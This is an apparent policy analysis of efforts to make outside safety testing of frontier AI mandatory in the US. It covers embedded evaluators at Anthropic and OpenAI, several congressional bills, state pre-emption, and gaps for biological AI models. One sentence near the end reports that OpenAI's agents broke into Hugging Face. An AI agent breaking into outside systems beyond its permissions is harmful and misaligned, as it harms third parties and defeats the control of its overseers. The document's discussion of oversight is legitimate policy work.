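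In September 2026 the two leading chatbot companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, promised much more intrusive checks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the pledge by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would verify that the company followed its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a matching pledge the same day, and both companies later signed the White House accord, which includes independent evaluation.

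In October, Anthropic began giving outside evaluators access to evidence about its safety work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish all of this evidence because some of it would help attackers or competitors. It therefore wants outsiders to examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. Six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, now have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

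These terms are better than many sceptics expected after Reuters reported, days earlier, that both companies wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish. But they don't extend to biology. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, has the lowest of three tiers of access. Its investigation is narrowly defined, and it needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider expanding those rights after the review.

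Anthropic's other named evaluator is the consulting firm Accenture. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

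In October, early in its programme, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed.

On 16 November, OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's findings are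 mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some. None of the four has announced an assessment of biological misuse.

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge. That seems right, since employees can normally talk to colleagues more freely than these assessors can.

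Gyges doubts that even a generous version of this arrangement could work. He argued in September, before Anthropic announced its terms, that METR has too few staff, is socially too close to AI companies and has only authority that Anthropic could revoke. METR's new right to criticise redactions partly addresses his objections, because a company that threw out its evaluators would now do so in public. But embarrassment is the only penalty, and a company might accept it if it believed it was falling behind a competitor.

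### What a mandate would change

A mandate would help most with failures that arise because companies control their own commitments. Anthropic can rewrite its policy and OpenAI can limit whom an assessor interviews, but neither can amend a statute. A law could give evaluators the right to publish while protecting dangerous details, and pay them from a fund that the companies don't control. It could also require a common test and reporting format, so that a company's ranking didn't depend on which competitors it chose for comparison.

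A law that only holds companies to their published promises would achieve much less, because a company can adopt a weaker policy and then follow it. California's law of this kind has applied since January 2026, and Anthropic dropped its pledge the following month, though it addresses such laws partly through a separate compliance framework.

No law would remove the ambiguity in biological tests. Voluntary action has an advantage here, because a company unsure about its own model can add safeguards as a precaution, as Anthropic did. A regulator who ordered the same safeguards might have to prove in court that they were necessary. Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring certain safeguards whenever a test fails to rule out serious risk, but this would also restrict some harmless models.

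A single test before release would also miss changes like those SecureBio found within weeks. For hosted models, the law would need to require repeated testing or a report whenever a developer significantly weakened a safeguard.

Voluntary programmes can still help legislators work out the details. Anthropic and METR are finding out what evaluators need to see and how to handle redactions, which legislators would have had to guess if they had written a law earlier. These lessons are a reason to write the access rules carefully, and perhaps to let an agency revise them. They are less of a reason to delay a law indefinitely, because the companies decide how much anyone learns from voluntary programmes.

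A mandate would change more for developers of biological AI models, because most have no testing programme and face little public pressure to start one. It would also be harder to write, because there are no agreed tests to require. The protein designers' promise about DNA suppliers was easier to turn into a rule. The November 2026 screening policy will impose a similar duty on federally funded life scientists, whether or not they signed the statement.

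## The bills before the US Congress and what could turn practice into law

Several bills before the US Congress would turn some of the chatbot companies' voluntary practices into legal duties. The American AI Security Act would have a government agency review a powerful model before its release. The FRONTIER Act takes nearly the opposite approach, allowing the company to release the model while government-licensed private verifiers assess its safety work. Neither bill would clearly apply to a protein or genome model.

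### Review by the National Security Agency

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. MeriTalk, a publication about government technology, reports that developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to each "covered" model and information about its training, safety tests and planned release. The NSA would check whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would have to provide this access and information before a model's first release and again after any substantial modification.

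The NSA would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30. If it found a problem, the developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations before releasing the model. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. OpenAI's June plan has a similar rule for missed deadlines, but under that plan CAISI's recommendations would not be binding.

In CBS News' *N.J. Rep. Josh Gottheimer calls for artificial intelligence guardrails with bipartisan bill*, Gottheimer argues that the government should test new models itself and either approve them or ask for changes. He has also said that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. Clearances could matter a lot in biology, where a tester may need to compare a model's answers with classified information about past weapons programmes. But the NSA specialises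 in codes and computer networks, so it would have to hire or borrow biologists to run such tests.

The deadline could also be hard to meet. If five developers each released six new or substantially modified models a year, the NSA would have 30 reviews a year. If each review took 30 days, it would have two or three under way at any time, and if each took 60 days, about five. A developer that expected the agency to fall behind might do better to wait than to negotiate.

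### Private verifiers with a government licence

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, led the writing of the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), introduced on 23 July 2026. Under the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a company's duties would grow with its size. The revenue and spending figures in the table cover the previous three years.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
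|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a licensed verifier for continuous assessment |

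The annual auditor would check whether a company followed its own framework. The verifier would have the harder job of judging whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough. The bill's one standard for this judgment is that a company must reduce catastrophic risk until the model's expected benefits outweigh it, considering how likely and how large both are. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, for example because the model gave help with a biological weapon beyond what is publicly available.

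This standard sets no numerical threshold and specifies no test. A verifier assessing a chatbot that speeds up vaccine research would have to weigh the lives it might save against a small, unmeasured chance of an epidemic, and two careful verifiers could reach opposite conclusions. The bill would create a mandate but leave competing verification firms to propose their own benchmarks and methods when they apply for a licence. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would decide whether those benchmarks and methods were adequate.

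Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, sees this as a strength, because Congress would not "freeze a single testing method into statute". The government could revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. This gives verifiers a real incentive to be careful, but it works slowly for a risk like a pandemic, because a lenient verifier could keep its licence for years before anything went wrong. Companies would also hire their own verifiers. The bill requires verifiers to be independent of the AI industry, but it doesn't adopt the Belfer Center's suggestion to pay them from a common fund.

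After a bad assessment, the verifier would send its report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time. The company would have 14 days to describe what it would do, and the verifier another seven to say whether that was enough. The bill sets penalties of up to $1 million a day for refusing access, missing reports or misleading officials. It sets no specific penalty for rejecting the verifier's advice, but the department could write rules requiring corrective action in some circumstances.

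The government could suspend a model only if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary of Commerce could then issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, followed by a renewable final order of 90 days. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to be able to act earlier, when a verifier finds a gap in a company's safeguards.

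### Timing and open weights

Suppose a very large developer plans to release a model on 1 March, the day after its verifier submits a report. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would publish its own risk assessment and release the model that day. The verifier's next regular report might not arrive until the end of August. The verifier would have to report sooner if it realised its earlier findings no longer held, and Commerce could order an extra assessment, but nobody outside the company would have to approve the model before release. Under the American AI Security Act, the developer would give the NSA access on 1 March and might have to wait until the end of April to release the model.

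For a hosted chatbot, the FRONTIER Act's approach has advantages over a single review before release, because the verifier would keep monitoring as the company changed its safeguards and would also examine models used only internally. For an open-weight model, a finding months after release would come too late. An emergency order would cover modified copies, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly acted together with them, so anyone else who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them. Congress could fix much of this by requiring the verifier's opinion before a company published any weights.

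Government delay would favour developers under both bills. Under one bill, if the NSA missed its deadline for a model, the developer could release that model. Under the FRONTIER Act, companies would not have to hire a verifier until the department had licensed one with room for clients, and they would then have up to a year to do so. If Congress passed the bill in mid-2027 and the department issued the first licence in mid-2028, the first assessments might not start until mid-2029. If no verifier qualified, the duty would never start. The publication and audit duties for large developers don't depend on licensing, so they would apply about a year after the bill became law.

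### Whether ESM3 would be covered

ESM3 would fall outside the FRONTIER Act, as it does California's law, because it used far too little compute and may not count as general. Even a far larger successor from a nonprofit would probably reach only the bottom tier, where the developer publishes a report but need not hire an outside tester. The bill lets officials raise the compute threshold but not lower it, so they couldn't bring in biological models later.

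The bill's definition of risk would suit biological models quite well. It excludes information already available elsewhere in a similar form, which may cover many of a chatbot's answers to novices because they rearrange published material. The exclusion would not cover a new viral sequence from a genome model, since that sequence would not be publicly available. President Biden's revoked order also gave the sponsors a precedent for setting a lower threshold for biological models.

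It is less clear which models the American AI Security Act would cover. MeriTalk refers to "covered foundation models", and New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* refers to "the most powerful AI models", but neither gives a threshold. If the bill defines "foundation model" as the FRONTIER Act does, it probably wouldn't cover ESM3 either. If it lets the Commerce Department decide coverage by what a model might contribute to a weapon, the department could include a dangerous genome model. The department would then have to decide what to do about university groups, which can't easily give an unfinished model to an intelligence agency and wait two months.

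Another bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act*, shows how Congress could write such a power. It would have officials set "capability or other thresholds" for the models and developers it covers. Under that wording, officials could cover a small model trained on sensitive virus data, which a compute threshold would miss. But because the bill only requires incident reporting, the government would learn of a dangerous model only after something had gone wrong.

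Both main bills could still affect biological tools indirectly. A verifier or the NSA could examine whether a chatbot operates a protein model well enough to help an attacker. The FRONTIER Act excludes harm from a chatbot combined with other software if the chatbot "did not materially contribute", so a company might argue that the protein model provided the dangerous capability.

### The SAFE AI outline

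On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of a third bill, the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists mandatory safety frameworks, incident reporting and more transparency from frontier developers, with civil penalties and a "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Maloy, a Republican from Utah, says the bill would bring in "an outside set of eyes". These provisions are closer to the FRONTIER Act than to Gottheimer's bill.

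The SAFE AI Act differs mainly in being "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could adopt stricter rules. Beyer says the sponsors are still asking experts for advice on the text. The announcement is about frontier AI and doesn't mention biological models, so biosecurity groups have an opportunity to propose a clause for models trained on highly sensitive virus data. Adding one would be much easier now than after the sponsors had negotiated the scope with committees and companies.

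### The dispute over state laws

A federal law can pre-empt state laws, stopping states from enforcing their own rules on the same subject. The dispute over pre-emption has delayed federal AI legislation as much as disagreement about testing has. Obernolte and Trahan's first draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have blocked states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. The two wrote in *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) that Congress had to decide whether to "build a clear national framework" for AI. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), Trahan's office said the draft would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

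Unions, consumer groups and some AI safety advocates objected. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Companies reasonably complain about having to comply with dozens of different rules, but so far only a few states have laws on catastrophic AI risk, and those laws are similar. The stronger argument against pre-emption is that states can pass stricter rules while Congress is deadlocked.

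The FRONTIER Act would block a narrower range of state rules than the draft did, but with no end date. It would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside evaluation or report incidents. This ban would apply to rules for any "AI model", although the bill's own duties cover only frontier models.

The FRONTIER Act could prevent states from regulating biological models. If California required outside testing of protein models trained on sensitive virus data, a developer could argue that the bill forbids states from imposing duties about outside evaluation of AI models. The state could reply that the bill defines catastrophic risk as something only a frontier model can cause, so the ban doesn't extend to smaller models. The state's reading seems slightly better, but a developer could spend years contesting it in court. Adding a sentence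 that limits the ban to frontier models would keep federal law from blocking state requirements for biological models while imposing none of its own.

Trahan is now rewriting the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. It would also widen incident reporting and add audits of companies that use AI to build better AI. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

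### Votes and the veto

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. By Lau and colleagues' count, they will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 of 100 in the Senate from January 2027. Bills that haven't passed by then lapse, so the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act and the American AI Security Act would have to introduce them again.

The White House opposes mandates. President Trump's June order offers only voluntary reviews. ML Strategies, a policy consultancy, reports that a model qualifies for a review by meeting classified thresholds for cyber capability, so a model that was dangerous only in biology would not qualify. If the president vetoed a testing bill, Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him.

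| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed if every Democrat votes yes |
|---|---|---|
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | About 31 |

Winning over four Republican senators seems possible. In 2025, Republican Josh Hawley of Missouri and Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed mandatory government testing before release. Persuading 11 senators and 31 representatives to override a veto by a president of their own party is much harder. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, counts seven Republicans among the 26 founders of a new House caucus on AI safety, but joining a caucus is politically easier than voting to override a veto.

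Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, reaches a similar conclusion in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. He thinks 60 Senate votes for an AI bill are "probably possible", but that overriding a veto would be hard without weakening the rules so much that they did little good. He suggests attaching provisions to bills that Congress has to pass every year, because a president who vetoes such a bill loses everything else in it. Members are already trying to add limits on AI chip exports to the annual defence bill. Wiblin's examples of AI measures that might win very large majorities are whistleblower protections, incident reporting and kill switches, though he is less sure about those than about chip exports. He doesn't include compulsory testing.

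Public opinion helps supporters, but its effect on biological testing is easy to overstate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice. The question combined the two subjects, so many of those voters may have been thinking about electricity bills. The law firm expects the new majorities to push for frontier safety legislation, but says divided government makes the legislation's scope and timing uncertain.

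The administration has tried to block state regulation of AI, so the FRONTIER Act's pre-emption of state laws is the part most likely to persuade the president to sign it. Trahan's rewrite would make the bill easier for Democrats to support but remove much of the president's reason to sign. A compromise might combine compulsory audits with a few years of pre-emption, which is roughly what the June draft offered.

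### What could move testing into law

A serious incident would probably change the politics fastest. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. The bill was unveiled within days of the disclosure that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and the founders of the AI safety caucus cited the same breach in November. But none of these proposals had become law by early December, months after the summer's incidents.

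A biological incident could have a larger effect. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001, Congress passed a law within nine months that required laboratories possessing dangerous pathogens to register. If someone used AI to help make a pathogen, Congress might well respond in the same way, by regulating those who handle the material. It could require DNA synthesis screening, because DNA synthesis companies are easy to identify and a bill to require screening, S. 3741, already exists. Congress would be more likely to require model testing if investigators could show which model had helped and that a test would have revealed the danger.

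A model can also alarm legislators before anyone misuses it. According to LawAI, a legal research group, Trahan wrote that the announcement of Claude Mythos's cyber capabilities motivated her to support the Great American AI Act. Biological thresholds have had less effect. Congress passed no testing law after Anthropic and OpenAI began treating models as having reached their lower biological thresholds. An announcement that a model had reached a higher threshold, for help with new weapons, would be more alarming, but the companies decide when to make one.

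Legislators evidently don't think they need an agreed test before they can regulate general-purpose models. The FRONTIER Act would authorise several methods, and the EU's AI Act took effect without a harmonised standard. Biological models are different because few of their developers have a testing programme that a law could make compulsory. The new DNA screening policy can require verified software because a tester can check it with a known sequence, but nobody has an equally simple check for a genome model.

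Industry support for mandatory rules has grown quickly. OpenAI asked for them in September. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft that Anthropic gave to members of Congress, which would require covered developers to test for serious risks and undergo regular review by registered outside evaluators. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a near-term risk from one of a few sources, including biological weapons. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a broader outline on 30 November that included independent testing and government power to block unsafe models. Representative Greg Casar replied that slowing down was not enough and that Congress should ban AI too powerful to control.

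Industry support makes a law more likely by weakening the argument that testing would ruin the industry, but it does not guarantee one. AI and DNA companies asked in June for compulsory synthesis screening, and no law had resulted by mid-November. Companies also influence what a law covers. The makers of open biological models are mostly universities and nonprofits, and no comparable group of them has asked Congress to require testing.

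Rules that other legislatures copy have the best record. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites lawyers who think the draft's safety provisions draw on the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Baker Botts says Anthropic's draft also uses language from California, and the FRONTIER Act has the same 10²⁶ threshold as California's law. But California's definitions omit biological models, so legislators who copy them omit those models too. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that disagreements over definitions and scope have often been significant obstacles to legislation. This gives sponsors another reason to reuse a definition that has already passed.

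A single state could have a large influence by writing a good definition of a high-risk biological model. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won full control of six more state governments, and expect that states may move faster than Congress. The European Commission could have a similar effect by deciding that a model can be general within biology.

### How likely each kind of mandate is

A federal law that requires outside assessment of the largest general-purpose model developers by the end of 2028 seems somewhat less likely than not, perhaps 40%. Both parties have sponsors, the two leading developers want some version of it, and the practices already exist. The president's opposition is the main obstacle. A law that makes companies wait for government approval before release is much less likely, perhaps 15%, because earlier bills of that kind stalled. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence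 Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) shows no action on Hawley and Blumenthal's bill after it was referred to a committee in September 2025. A 2024 Senate bill with a federal review office and compulsory red-teaming standards is "now defunct", according to AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024). Its sponsors introduced it only two weeks before that Congress ended, so its failure is weaker evidence that such a law would not pass.

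The chance that Congress requires testing of biological AI models by the end of 2028 is probably about 5%. None of the main bills clearly covers these models, there is no agreed test, and synthesis screening is a simpler option for members worried about engineered pathogens. A narrower requirement is more likely, at perhaps 20%. A state might require a test of models trained on sensitive virus data, the EU might bring a few large models under its AI Act, or a US agency might make testing a condition of research grants.

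The grant condition may be the most practical of these. It needs no vote in Congress, many developers depend on federal money, and the administration has just used the same method for DNA screening. But the administration's July policy on high-risk research generally leaves out purely computational work, so officials would have to reverse a recent decision. A later president could also withdraw the condition.

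These percentages are rough judgements, and a single incident could make them obsolete. Some developments in the next two years would justify revising them.

| When | What to look for | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2027 | A new FRONTIER Act or the text of the SAFE AI Act has a separate threshold for biological models | Congress might regulate them along with chatbots |
| 2027 | Four Republican senators cosponsor a bill with compulsory outside testing | The bill could pass the Senate, though 11 would be needed to survive a veto |
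| Late 2027 | The annual defence bill includes AI testing | The president would have to reject the whole bill to stop it |
| 2027 | A state law defines high-risk biological models by their data or capabilities | Other states and Congress would have wording to copy |
| 2027 or 2028 | The White House extends its policy on high-risk research to model development | Grant holders might need a review before publishing some models |
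| 2027 or 2028 | CAISI publishes a test of a genome or protein model, and other laboratories get the same results | A mandate could name a workable test |
| 2027 or 2028 | The European Commission classes a biological model as general-purpose | The EU could require its developer to red-team it if it also found systemic risk |
| 2028 | The leading presidential candidates support compulsory testing | The threat of a veto might end in January 2029 |
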